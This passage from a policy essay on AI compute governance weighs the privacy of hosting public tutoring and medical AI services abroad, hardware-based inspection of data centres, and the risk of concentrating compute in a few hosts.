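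The first problem with hosting is privacy. Patients' symptoms and children's mistakes would pass through a data center that another government may control. Under the disclosure proposal, companies log transcripts of ordinary requests. If a customer's agreement forbids them to retain data, they leave out the transcripts but still log the account, the model and the number of tokens. That should be enough for a public service running an approved model, and a treaty should make it the standard arrangement.

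Technology may eventually allow stronger protection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes devices that tap a data centre's network and a secure environment that repeats some of the computing to check it. Inspectors would receive only a report in a format agreed beforehand. They could use it to confirm that the approved tutor produced nearly all the traffic without learning what any child had asked. But even totals can be sensitive. If medical questions from one province suddenly rose, the host might learn of an epidemic before the government announced it.

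The other drawback is that a ministry would depend on its host, and the guarantees against withdrawal described earlier would matter more if it had no chips at all. Hosting also concentrates the danger, because a single host for every low- and middle-income country would have about 410,000 H100s and could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under two hours. It would be better to have several hosts, some in neutral countries, and to inspect them at least as strictly as AI companies. The clinics' 36 chips would need more than two years for the same run, so a ministry that wants them at home should be free to keep them there.
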